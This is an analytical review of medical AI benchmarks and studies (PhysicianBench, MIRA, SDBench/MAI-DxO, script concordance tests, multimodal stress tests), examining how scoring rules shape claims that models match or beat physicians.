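- An LLM judge marks reasoning and notes against a rubric as pass, partial or fail.

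The third method has the same problems as rubric marking. The most objective checks cover only whether the agent placed the right order or found the right number, and the judge has to assess much of the clinical reasoning.

GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of tasks in a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 followed with 31.7%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro was the best open model at 18.7%. Three of the twelve models also appeared in the July 2026 comparison on MedAgentBench:

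| Model | MedAgentBench | PhysicianBench, one attempt | PhysicianBench, all three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.3% | 6.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.4% | 46.3% | 28.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 17.0% | 5.0% |

Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on MedAgentBench, but GPT-5.5 completed almost eight times as many PhysicianBench tasks. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation between the two benchmarks, but a high MedAgentBench score doesn't guarantee success on longer tasks.

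PhysicianBench's strict scoring understates how much of the work agents do correctly. A task counts only if the agent passes every checkpoint, and the average task has 6.7. An agent that passed each checkpoint 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of tasks. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 passed 77.7% of the individual steps on PhysicianBench but scored 33.0% for complete tasks, even with three attempts. Strict scoring makes sense if nobody will check the agent's work. If a doctor reviews every order, the share of correct steps may be more informative, though a few missing steps can still matter more than many correct ones.

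The two scores can move in opposite directions. When the same study ran GPT-5.4 with software designed for healthcare agents, the model's score for complete tasks rose to 36.0%, but its score for individual steps fell to 73.2%. A PhysicianBench result therefore describes a model together with its software.

GPT-5.5 completed 28% of tasks in all three attempts and an estimated 57% in at least one. If every task had been equally difficult, its 46% success rate would have led it to complete only about 10% in all three, so its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. It completed some tasks every time and failed others every time, but on more than a quarter the result varied between attempts. A hospital could assign to doctors the tasks that the model always fails, but it could not easily plan for those with unpredictable results.

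### Where agents fail on PhysicianBench

On average, half of the failed checkpoints concerned clinical reasoning. Actions and written notes each accounted for just under a fifth, and finding data for about an eighth. Liu and colleagues conclude that interpreting clinical information is the main bottleneck. But these shares also depend on how many checkpoints of each kind the tasks contain. If half of all checkpoints tested reasoning, half of the failures would concern reasoning even if every kind were equally hard.

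In the team's closer comparison of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, both models rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion. More often they were on the right track but left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some of those omissions could hurt a patient. But as with Zhao and colleagues' laboratory reports, there are no physicians' scores for comparison, so we don't know how often a good specialist would leave out the same points.

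The most common error in placing orders was that the agent wrote the correct action in its note but never created the order. That answer would earn full marks in an exam or a written consultation, but in a hospital, a colleague might read the note and assume that the test or drug had been ordered. MedAgentBench's short tasks can detect a missing order, but they don't test whether an agent forgets one when carrying out a long plan.

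Claude Opus 4.6 also sometimes contradicted the record. In one case it said a patient was not taking a stomach-acid drug, although the record listed one, pantoprazole. GPT-5.5 made more requests and quoted the record more accurately. Making more requests is not enough by itself, since Kimi-K2.6 averaged slightly more than GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks.

The twelve models date from spring 2026 or earlier, so the best agents may now do better on PhysicianBench. But a newer model had similar results on *HealthAgentBench* (2026), another suite of long tasks, where the best agent, Claude Code with Opus 5.5, completed 57.3%. The tasks include correcting a faulty chest X-ray report by consulting the images and earlier studies.

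### An agent and physicians in a simulated emergency department

PhysicianBench has no human score, but *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, 2026) tested physicians and an agent in the same simulation. The agent, MIRA, handled 574 emergency cases built from MIMIC-IV. A second model played the patient and answered questions using only the history in the patient's notes. MIRA could examine the patient, order tests and scans, prescribe drugs, schedule operations and arrange admission, so it covered more of a doctor's work than systems that order tests in simulated diagnosis, such as Microsoft's MAI-DxO.

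Two groups of physicians each worked through 311 of the cases with the same tools. One group had four board-certified physicians, and the other had four residents and two board-certified physicians, a mix closer to the usual staffing of a German emergency department.

| | MIRA | Board-certified group | Mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 87.8% | 78.1% | 71.1% |
| Examined the patient | 97.1% | 87.8% | 88.4% |
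| Share of the original blood tests ordered | 51.1% | 28.3% | 34.6% |
| Share of the original scans ordered | 55.3% | 61.5% | 62.5% |

MIRA diagnosed about 30 more of the 311 patients correctly than the board-certified group did, a difference too large to attribute to chance. It also followed treatment guidelines more often. These results are strong evidence that an agent can match or beat physicians at work that goes well beyond answering exam questions, at least in this simulation. Agents with current models might do better, since MIRA's planning tool used o1, an OpenAI model from 2024.

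But the simulation may have put the physicians at a disadvantage. Hospital doctors usually order blood tests in panels that return many results at once. Ferber and colleagues left out the panels to make the task harder for the agent, so everyone had to choose from a list of 246 individual tests. The original patients had about 36 blood results each. Selecting that many is easy for a model but tedious for a person, which may be why the physicians ordered fewer. MIRA's largest lead was in pancreatitis, where it scored 95.2% and the board-certified group scored 78.6%. Doctors usually rely on a blood test to diagnose that disease, so some of the gap could come from tests the physicians never selected.

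MIRA's tools also prevented the errors that were most common in MedAgentBench. They accepted only valid codes, so the agent could not order a test that didn't exist, but it could still enter the wrong details. A physician reviewed 468 of the agent's prescriptions, for 56 patients, and found no serious drug interactions or conflicts with recorded allergies, but 11 prescriptions had the wrong dose and 15 had the wrong route.

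In a separate experiment, MIRA had to decide whether to admit or discharge 40 patients with a blood clot in the lung. It admitted all 20 who needed hospital care, but also 6 of the 20 who could safely have gone home. Admitting a patient unnecessarily is safer than wrongly sending one home, but it takes up a bed and exposes the patient to the risks of a hospital stay.

The choice of cases limits the main result the most. Every patient had one of eight diagnoses, including appendicitis, pneumonia and a lung clot. The team kept only patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched the one at discharge, and reviewers removed 26 cases that lacked essential information. These choices made the answer key reliable, but they excluded patients whom their first doctors had misdiagnosed and whose diagnosis changed only as the illness developed.

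## How do benchmarks test forming and revising a diagnosis?

Doctors usually begin with several possible diagnoses and change their minds as results arrive. A correct final diagnosis is weak evidence that they did this well, because someone can settle on it too early and still be right. Some researchers therefore measure how much a single new finding changes a model's assessment. Others ask for the full list of possible diagnoses, called the differential diagnosis, or make the model request every finding. Their results seem to conflict. In one 2026 study, models failed more than 80% of the questions about differential diagnoses, but in two other 2026 studies they beat physicians.

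### How far one result should change a diagnosis

Suppose the doctor of the woman with the swollen calf starts with a 30% chance of a lung clot and orders a blood test. In this invented example, the test has a sensitivity of 95%, so it is positive in 95% of people who have a clot. Its specificity is only 40%, so it is negative in just 40% of people who have no clot, because surgery and many illnesses also raise the result. Among 1,000 women like her, the results would be:

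| | Lung clot | No lung clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive test | 285 | 420 | 705 |
| Negative test | 15 | 280 | 295 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

After a positive result, her chance of a clot is 285 in 705, or about 40%. After a negative result, it is 15 in 295, or about 5%. Bayes' rule expresses the same calculation as a formula:

> P(clot | result) = P(result | clot) × P(clot) / P(result)

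For a positive result, this is 0.95 × 0.30 / 0.705, or 0.40.

A negative result should therefore greatly lower the doctor's estimate of the chance of a clot, while a positive one should raise it only slightly. In this example, six out of ten women with a positive test have no clot. A doctor who took the positive result as proof and stopped considering pneumonia and heart failure would be committing premature closure, which means settling on one diagnosis while others are still possible.

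Few real cases come with figures like these. For example, nobody has counted how often a clot is the cause of breathlessness in 62-year-old women with mild heart failure, a twenty-year smoking history and a recent knee replacement. Researchers who want to score a change of belief therefore usually compare it with the judgement of experienced doctors.

### Script concordance tests

Medical educators use script concordance tests to assess judgement under uncertainty. Each item gives a short case, a diagnosis under consideration and one new finding. The test-taker rates how the finding changes the likelihood of the diagnosis, from −2 (much less likely) to +2 (much more likely). An item about the woman with the swollen calf might give a lung clot as the diagnosis and a positive blood test as the new finding. By the figures above, a sensible answer would be +1, or −2 if the test were negative.

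The answer key comes from a panel of experienced clinicians, who often disagree, so less popular answers get partial credit. In the usual method, the panel's most common answer gets one mark, and each other answer gets its number of votes divided by the number for the most common answer. If six of ten panel members chose +1, three chose 0 and one chose +2, those answers would get 1, 0.5 and 0.17 marks.

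SCT-Bench, which McCoy and colleagues published in 2025, applies this method to models. Its 750 items come from ten international datasets, and Warner and colleagues note that some ask about a test or a treatment instead of a diagnosis. According to Jiang and colleagues, the study compared ten models with students, residents and attending physicians. Even models built for reasoning scored much lower than they do on multiple-choice exams. These models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. *ER-Reason* (2025), a related benchmark, reports that the study tested four models, not ten, and that they consistently did worse than expert clinicians.

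The comparison with exam scores means little, because the panel members disagree with each other and so almost no one could get full marks. In the example above, the panel members themselves would average 77%. The comparison with clinicians and the pattern of extreme answers are more informative. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training models to reason step by step may lead them to commit too early.

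But models and doctors may also use the scale differently. "Much more likely" has no fixed meaning, so a model could correctly raise the chance of a clot from 30% to 40%, rate that change +2 and lose most of the mark. Asking for percentages would show whether the models change their estimates sharply or give extreme ratings to small changes.

ER-Reason tests how a model revises its assessment repeatedly as evidence accumulates, instead of just once. It draws on 25,174 deidentified notes from 3,437 emergency patients. Physicians wrote 194 cases containing 787 script concordance items, about four per case. Scores depend on both the direction and the size of each revision. MedCaseReasoning does not test this kind of updating.

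The weak point of ER-Reason is its panel, which has only three emergency physicians because the annotation takes so much expertise and time. If two choose +1 and one chooses 0, just one physician switching from +1 to 0 would make 0 the best answer. Both benchmarks also supply the diagnosis to consider and the finding to weigh, so neither tests whether a model would have thought of a clot or asked about the leg.

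### Why models "fail" most differential questions

*Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a free online medical reference. Each case proceeds in stages, with questions about the differential diagnosis, the tests to order, the final diagnosis and the management, plus some miscellaneous questions. The models could see the earlier stages when they answered the later ones. Each model worked through every case three times, giving about nine answers each time, for a total of 16,254 answers across all models.

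HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports that failure rates were highest for the differential diagnosis (above 80%) and lowest for the final diagnosis (below 40%). Rao and colleagues conclude that models "collapse prematurely" onto single answers when they should keep several possibilities open.

However, "failure" here means any answer that missed a correct option or included an incorrect one. The manual's questions ask the reader to select all the options that apply. The models answered in free text, and medical students matched each answer to the options.

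Suppose such a question offered eight possible causes of the woman's breathlessness, five of them correct. A model would fail if it chose all five but also added panic attack, or if it chose only the lung clot. A model that judged each option correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, would get the question right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸). This all-or-nothing scoring is much less demanding for a final diagnosis, which normally has one right answer.

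The study's other results support this explanation. Overall accuracy ranged from 81% to 90%, and accuracy was about 21 percentage points lower on differential questions than on final diagnoses. These figures are consistent with failure rates above 80% only if accuracy gives credit for partly correct answers. The models did worse on differentials, but the 21-point gap is much smaller than the failure rates suggest.

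The failure rate can't establish premature closure either, because a list that is too short and a list that is too long both count as failures. Counting missing and surplus conditions separately would show which error was more common.

To compare the basic models, the team also left optional reasoning settings off and disabled web search where it could, so the scores probably understate what the same models can do in ordinary use. No physicians took the test, and Rao and colleagues say they did not design it to compare models with people. A doctor who had to reproduce the manual's exact list might also fail most of the differential questions.

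### The PrIME-LLM score

Rao and colleagues combined the five kinds of question into a single score, PrIME-LLM, which they designed to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy on each kind of question along one of five axes, join the points to form a pentagon, and divide its area by that of a perfect model's pentagon. The lines from the centre to the corners cut the pentagon into five triangles, and the area of each depends on the product of two neighbouring accuracies. With evenly spaced axes, the score is therefore:

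> PrIME-LLM = (a₁a₂ + a₂a₃ + a₃a₄ + a₄a₅ + a₅a₁) / 5

A model with an accuracy of 0.80 on all five kinds scores 0.64, which is 0.16 below its average accuracy only because the formula multiplies accuracies together. A model with 0.95 on four kinds and 0.20 on the fifth has the same average accuracy and scores 0.62, so near-total failure on one kind lowers the score by only another 0.02.

The published scores fit this arithmetic. Overall accuracy ranged from 0.81 to 0.90, which gives squares of 0.66 and 0.81, and PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 for Gemini 1.5 Flash to 0.78 for Grok 4. Most of the drop from accuracy to PrIME-LLM is therefore not evidence of weak differentials. The two measures also ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98, although Rao and colleagues argue that PrIME-LLM reveals differences that accuracy hides.

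The order of the chart's axes can also change a model's PrIME-LLM score. If a model scores 1.0 on three kinds of question and 0.5 on the other two, its PrIME-LLM score is 0.65 when the two weak kinds are next to each other on the chart and 0.60 when they are not. Five separate accuracies would be easier to interpret.

### A model and two physicians at triage

Two weeks after the Rao study, *Science* published one that reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Brodeur and colleagues tested a model from OpenAI's 2024 o1 series. Jiang and colleagues describe five experiments, including one on probabilistic reasoning and one on management, with a baseline of several hundred physicians. The model matched or exceeded the physicians at text-based triage and at reasoning under uncertainty.

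Another comparison used 76 real patients from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. At several points between triage (the first quick assessment on arrival) and admission, the model and two experienced physicians each gave a differential diagnosis for the same patients, using only what was in the electronic record at that point. Other physicians then marked the answers without knowing who had written them.

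Epocrates reports that, at triage, the model identified the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the two physicians. Brodeur and colleagues found that the model's lead was greatest "where there is the least information available". If models were especially poor at early diagnosis, the lead should have been smallest at triage.

The model led the better physician by nine patients out of 76. With so few cases, each percentage has a margin of error of about 11 points either way, so chance could account for part of the difference. The triage result alone is better evidence that the model was about as good as the physicians than that it was better, although it also did at least as well as they did at the later stages.

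In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected to the claim that the model had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. The task was to write a second opinion, not to make decisions in real time or manage a patient. The physicians in the comparison could not see or question the patients. At triage, the record of the woman with the swollen calf might list only breathlessness and a fast pulse. A doctor at her bedside could ask about recent operations and look at her legs.

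### How SDBench simulates a consultation

A benchmark called SDBench tests the decision about what to find out next, which nobody had to make in the Boston comparison. Microsoft used it in a study of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which *Science* published in October 2026. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes how the benchmark works.

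SDBench is based on 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s clinicopathological conferences. The test-taker, a model or a physician, starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 29-year-old woman who still has a sore throat, with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, despite treatment with antibiotics. The test-taker can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis, which ends the case.

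A second model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and answers the requests. It reveals a finding only when someone asks for it, refuses vague requests and does not interpret results. If the woman with the swollen calf were an SDBench patient, the Gatekeeper would describe her calf only to someone who asked about her legs or examined them. SDBench therefore gives much less help than a written vignette does.

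Test-takers often order tests that the original patient never had. At first, the Gatekeeper reported these results as unavailable, but this discouraged reasonable lines of enquiry and revealed that the real doctors had not ordered the tests. Nori and colleagues therefore had it invent realistic results that fitted the rest of the case, without disclosing that they were invented. Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's answers, both real and invented. They flagged eight as potentially problematic and judged that none gave away the diagnosis.

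The Gatekeeper still has access to the diagnosis when it invents a result, so some invented results may be more helpful than real ones would be. Invented normal results probably have little effect. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), removing key normal findings from CPC-Bench cases lowered diagnostic accuracy by only 2–3%.

*Safe to Stop?* (2026) takes the opposite approach with 1,834 emergency patients who had abdominal pain. Its simulation returns only results from the patient's record. If the record has no result for a test, the simulation reports this and still charges for the test. Every result is real, but a model may again get a hint of what the real doctors thought from a missing result, and it cannot benefit from ordering a good test that the doctors overlooked.

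SDBench also estimates the cost of each diagnosis. It counts a round of questions and physical examination as one doctor's visit, at $300, and ordering a test ends the visit. A language model converts each test into US billing codes, and SDBench takes the price from a large American health system's 2023 price list. For the less than 2% of tests with no matching code, a model estimates the price.

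Under these rules, a doctor who asked the woman about her breathing, her operation and her legs before ordering anything would pay for one visit. A doctor who asked only about her breathing, ordered a CT scan and then asked about her legs would pay for two visits and the scan. The price discourages test-takers from ordering everything, but it does not include the risk the dye poses to her kidneys or the hours she might spend waiting.

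A third model scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5 by comparing it with the published one. A score of 4 or 5 counts as correct, because a doctor acting on that diagnosis would give largely the same treatment.

### MAI-DxO's results

MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, another chooses the tests that best distinguish between them, and a third argues against the leading diagnosis. A fourth looks for cheaper tests, and a fifth checks the work for inconsistencies. After each new finding, the panel debates and then decides whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

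EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) and DoNews' *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026) give the following results for the 304 difficult cases in the *Science* version:

| | Correct diagnosis | Estimated cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-DxO with GPT-5 | 83.2% | $5,430 |
| MAI-DxO with a budget | 80.9% | $2,241 |
| GPT-5 alone | 78.9% | $8,409 |
| Physicians with reference works | 36% | $4,725 |
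| Physicians without reference works | 22% | Not given |

Physicians' accuracy rose from 22% to 36% when they could use textbooks and online references. In the 2025 version, 21 physicians from the US and UK had to work without search engines, AI models or other online sources, because they could have found the published cases and answers there. They averaged 19.9%, which led to the much-repeated claim that MAI-DxO was four times as accurate as doctors. When physicians could use references, it was a little over twice as accurate.

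A 47-point difference is still far too large for the missing references to explain. The choice of physicians probably explains more of it. Of the 21 in the 2025 version, 17 worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, with a median of 12 years' experience. In practice, most would refer patients like these to a specialist, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge. They also spent only about 12 minutes on each case, having been asked to complete as many as possible. The scores of generalists working alone and quickly set a low standard for cases that a leading journal selected for their difficulty.

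The typical cases are therefore more informative. SDBench now includes 325 emergency patients, whom MAI-DxO diagnosed correctly about 80% of the time and physicians about 47%. The 2025 version had no such patients, so Nori and colleagues could not tell whether the results applied to everyday illness. They also could not measure how often the system diagnoses a serious disease in someone who doesn't have one, because every case in the journal ends with a diagnosis worth publishing.

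Memorization is unlikely to explain MAI-DxO's lead. In the 2025 version, the team set aside the 56 newest cases, most of which appeared after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones.

GPT-5 alone diagnosed 78.9% of the difficult cases, so the virtual panel adds less to accuracy than the publicity suggests. The panel's main benefit was to cut the estimated cost by about a third. Even so, the default version cost more per case than the physicians with references did, and only the version with a budget cost less.

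The panel's successes are also some evidence of premature closure in ordinary models. One patient in the *Science* version had falls, weak legs, easy bruising, bleeding gums and lost teeth. GPT-5 alone focused on nerve disease, ordered a series of tests and ended with a vague explanation that combined several causes. MAI-DxO linked the bleeding gums to an earlier stomach bypass and a diet low in fruit, suspected scurvy and confirmed it by measuring vitamin C.

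In the 2025 version, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. OpenAI's o3, working alone, settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and a recording of brain activity, and reached the wrong diagnosis for $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues found that o3 often kept to its first impression in cases where it disagreed with the panel, but they gave no figure. These examples support Rao and colleagues' complaint about premature closure better than the failure rate does, though they don't show that models are more prone to it than doctors.

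### Why these results are compatible

Both the Rao study and the *Science* version of SDBench tested GPT-5. In the Rao study, with its optional reasoning setting off, it failed more than 80% of the differential questions about textbook cases. In SDBench, without the panel, it correctly diagnosed 78.9% of much harder cases. The reasoning setting may explain some of this difference, but the tasks also differed.

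| Study | What the test-taker receives | What counts as success | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rao and colleagues | A case in stages, with the findings supplied | Every correct option and no incorrect one | None |
| Brodeur and colleagues, emergency cases | The patient's record so far | A differential that contains the right diagnosis or a very close one | Two experienced physicians |
| MAI-DxO study | A short summary, then whatever the test-taker requests | One final diagnosis that would lead to largely the same treatment | Generalists working alone |

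Suppose a model says that the woman with the swollen calf probably has a lung clot, but that pneumonia and heart failure are also possible. Under Rao and colleagues' rule, this answer would fail if the answer key also listed a flare-up of smoking-related lung disease. In the Boston comparison, it would pass because it includes the clot. In SDBench, the model would pass only if it gave the clot as its final diagnosis, and the two alternatives would earn no credit.

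Each rule suits a different purpose. A doctor who wants a reminder of dangerous possibilities needs a list that contains the right diagnosis, and a few extra conditions do little harm. If a hospital used the list to order tests automatically, missing and extra conditions would both matter, but one mistake would not make the rest of the list worthless.

MAI-DxO's 80% on the emergency cases would look like a serious weakness without the physicians' 47% for comparison. Rao and colleagues' failure rates have no similar comparison, so we can't tell from them whether models form differentials worse than doctors do. The simplest way to find out would be to give physicians the same 29 cases and mark their answers by the same rule.

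### Revising a diagnosis when the record changes

In SDBench and the Rao study, new findings add to the old ones and the patient's condition does not change during the test. In a hospital, a later finding can also cancel an earlier one. If a junior doctor writes that the woman's X-ray shows pneumonia and a radiologist corrects this the next morning, her doctors should drop pneumonia from the list. A model that only collects findings might keep it. Ferber and colleagues' emergency simulation left out patients whose diagnosis later changed.

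TIMER-Eval, a 2025 benchmark, comes closer to testing this kind of revision. Its questions require a model to combine entries from different dates in a patient's record, and the scoring checks whether the model identifies trends and keeps events in order. In an earlier benchmark, MedAlign, 55.3% of the instructions concerned the last quarter of the patient's timeline, so a model could do well by concentrating on the newest notes. One version of TIMER-Eval spreads its questions evenly across the timeline. But Jiang and colleagues point out that TIMER-Eval does not explicitly test whether a model recognises that a later entry replaces an earlier one.

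Another way to test revision is to give a model pairs of cases that differ in a single finding. If both of the woman's legs were swollen instead of one, a good model should rate a clot less likely and heart failure more likely. If the operation had been on her other knee and nothing else changed, its diagnosis should hardly change. A model that gave the same diagnosis in every version might be right about the original patient without having used the finding that matters. Jiang and colleagues report that dedicated tests of this kind are beginning to appear, along with tests of whether models preserve uncertainty. They add that it is not yet clear how well these tests would work for free-text reasoning about long records.

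## Do benchmarks test whether a model combines images with the rest of the evidence?

Few benchmarks test this. Many medical benchmarks are multimodal, meaning they use more than one kind of data, such as text and images. But a model can often answer their questions from the text alone, and many of the questions that do require the image require no other evidence.

Combining evidence, or integration, means using what one source shows to interpret another and noticing when the two conflict. Suppose the chest X-ray of the woman with the swollen calf shows a small hazy patch at the edge of one lung. The patch would suggest pneumonia in a patient with a fever and a cough, but she has no fever and had a knee replacement ten days ago, so it could be lung tissue that a clot has cut off from its blood supply. Suppose also that the ultrasound of her leg shows no clot, although her notes describe a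 swollen, tender left calf. A doctor who looked only at the scan would think a clot in the leg less likely, but one who compared it with the notes might notice that it is labelled "right leg" and order a scan of the left.

### Asking the same questions without the image

The simplest check is to remove the images and ask the same questions. With five options, random guessing scores 20%. A model that scores 80% with images and 60% without them therefore keeps 40 of its 60 points above chance when the images are removed.

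This removal test measures the questions more than the model. A model that can answer from the text may still use the image when it has one, as a doctor would. Refusals also distort the result, because a model that sensibly declines to interpret a missing image gets no marks. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) describes a more detailed version, which also replaces the image with a blank one, a scrambled one and a similar-looking one with a different correct answer.

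### Microsoft's six stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness*, a 2025 paper by Gu, Fu and colleagues at Microsoft, puts six models through six stress tests. It examines six benchmarks, but the first five tests use only questions from two journals, the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and *JAMA*. Each question has some text, often a short vignette, and at least one image. The table shows accuracy with and without the images.

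| Model | NEJM questions | JAMA questions | 175 NEJM questions that need the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9% → 67.6% | 86.6% → 82.9% | 66.3% → 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0% → 65.0% | 84.8% → 74.9% | 67.4% → 37.1% |
| o3 | 80.9% → 67.0% | 84.8% → 82.7% | 61.7% → 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 75.9% → 66.5% | 80.5% → 78.4% | 58.9% → 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 66.9% → 37.3% | 69.9% → 68.9% | 46.3% → 3.4% |
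| DeepSeek-VL2 | 33.2% → 25.3% | 38.2% → 32.6% | Not given |

On the NEJM questions, GPT-5 scored 61 points above chance with the images and about 48 above without them. The last column shows the second test, for which clinicians picked 175 questions that nobody should be able to answer without the image, because the text asks little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 46 points above chance on these questions with the images and still scored 18 above without them. GPT-4o scored far below chance without the images because it usually refused to answer, which was the better response.

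The third and fourth tests changed the options of these 175 questions to find out how models guessed correctly. When the team shuffled the options without showing the images, GPT-5 answered ten fewer questions correctly and o3 eleven fewer, while o4-mini's score did not fall. Gu and colleagues take this as a sign that models rely on the answer's position. But with images, GPT-5 answered eight more questions correctly after shuffling. Shuffling should not help a model, so chance may account for much of the change in both directions.

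Replacing the wrong options had a much larger effect. As the team swapped up to four of them for unrelated options from other questions, GPT-5's score without images fell steadily from 37.7% to 20.0%, the score expected from guessing. Its advantage over guessing had therefore come from the original set of options. The model may have memorized the published question or exploited question writers' tendency to choose wrong options that resemble the right one.

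With images, the same change raised GPT-5's score from 66.3% to 90.9%. Once the options held no clues, GPT-5 scored 20% without the images and 91% with them. The unrelated options were easier to reject, but a model could reject them only by using the image. This is strong evidence that GPT-5 uses images, yet the rise counts as a weakness in the paper's overall robustness score.

A variant of this test replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without an image, "Unknown" was the most honest choice, but GPT-5 chose the right disease 42.9% of the time, slightly more often than before.

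For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues replaced the image in each of 40 NEJM questions with one that fitted a wrong option, which then became the correct answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%, while GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%. Gu and colleagues conclude that the stronger models rely on learned links between images and answers. However, a model that ignored the new image and repeated its old answer would nearly always be wrong, so GPT-5 must have followed the new image about half the time. On one question, it correctly changed its answer from dermatomyositis to endocarditis and then to lichen planus as the images changed, but it missed porphyria. The new images may also have been harder to interpret, as Gu and colleagues acknowledge, and they give no doctors' scores for comparison.

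The sixth test looked at the models' explanations. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on about 100 questions lowered the accuracy of every model except o4-mini. The team also read explanations by hand and found correct answers based on features that were not in the image, and early misreadings that later steps reinforced. They give examples but no count, so we can't tell how common these errors were.

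The 2024 study of GPT-4 with vision by Jin, Chen and colleagues had already found such errors behind correct answers. *Answers of vision-language models persist after lesions are erased from medical images* (Gurram, Challagulla and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the study as finding them most often in the model's understanding of the image.

### Is the model or the question at fault?

A model can answer correctly without the image by reading the text well. The exam question about the woman with the swollen calf states that her chest X-ray shows no abnormality. Attaching the X-ray would make the question multimodal, but a good doctor could still answer it without looking at the image. If a model does the same, that is a flaw in the question rather than in the model.

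Clinicians' ratings of the benchmarks in Gu and colleagues' study support this reply. The clinicians judged that the JAMA questions demand a good deal of reasoning but can mostly be answered from the text, so GPT-5's loss of only four points on them is what we would expect from a competent reader. They judged that VQA-RAD, a set of short questions about radiology images, requires the images but little reasoning. They rated only the NEJM questions highly on both reasoning and the need for images.

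The reply does not cover the 175 questions whose text gives no clue to the answer. Those questions test whether a model can recognise a disease from a picture, but they too fail to test integration, because they include no patient history to combine with the image.

Benchmark questions sometimes contain clues to the answers that no reader would notice. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on the public training questions from ReXVQA, a very large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays, with all the images removed. On the benchmark's held-out test, this model beat the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had no access to the X-rays, so it must have learned patterns in how the questions and options were written. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence that a model can read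 an X-ray.

### MedXpertQA and newer models

*MedXpertQA* (Zuo, Qu and colleagues, 2025), the difficult exam-style benchmark, also has 2,000 questions with images, taken from licensing exams, radiology exams and the NEJM's image quizzes. The questions have five options each and average about 149 tokens, ten times as long as those in VQA-RAD. Many include a patient's history and test results. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 56% on a sample of them, compared with 46% for medical students and trainees preparing for their licensing exams.

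These questions look more like integration, since they provide both a patient and a picture. But Zuo and colleagues filtered them for difficulty and variety, which does not guarantee that the picture is necessary. Asadi and colleagues' removal test shows that it often isn't:

| Model | With images | Without images | Share of points above chance that needed no image |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
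| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro gained the most from the images, about 40 points. It also scored lowest without them, perhaps because it refused more often. Asadi and colleagues state that, in every comparison, the model's score without images was larger than its gain from adding them. Their own counts for Gemini 3 Pro on MedXpertQA contradict this, since it scored 37.9 points without images and gained 39.9 with them. They also don't subtract the 20 points that guessing would earn.

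They also removed every question that at least one of the three models had answered correctly without the image, which left 514 of the 2,000. Scores on these were much lower, at 52.3% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 40% for the other two. If three models guessed at random, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck alone could remove almost half. The removal of three-quarters of the benchmark therefore does not mean that all those questions are faulty. Gemini 3 Pro's 52.3% on the remaining questions is good evidence that it uses images, because it had answered all of them wrong without one.

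The wording of the prompt can also affect how well a model does without the image. Asadi and colleagues normally removed the image without mentioning it. When they told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell in most categories. Developers who use such a prompt to screen out questions that can be answered from the text alone may therefore miss some of them.

A missing image can also be dangerous outside a benchmark. If the woman's X-ray failed to upload, a model could still give her doctor a convincing description of it. On 200 questions about images that did not exist, the leading models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. When the team repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose such images, its answers often included serious conditions such as heart attacks and melanoma.

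### Erasing only the lesion

Removing a whole image is a crude change, because a model may react to a missing image but still fail to use the details of one it is given. Gurram and colleagues instead erased single lesions, such as a bowel polyp, from 219 images and used software to fill the gaps with plausible tissue. In a second copy of each image, they made the same edit elsewhere and left the lesion intact. They asked the same question about both copies, such as "Is there a polyp in this image?" A model that relies on the lesion should answer no for the first copy and yes for the second.

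Nine commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, were right about 83–89% of the original images. When the lesion was erased, they still reported it in 41–62% of the images. None reported a finding in a blank image, so a test that only replaced the images with blank ones would have missed the problem. Some erasures may have left traces of the lesion, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the models still reported the lesion 43% of the time on 20 erased images that specialists accepted.

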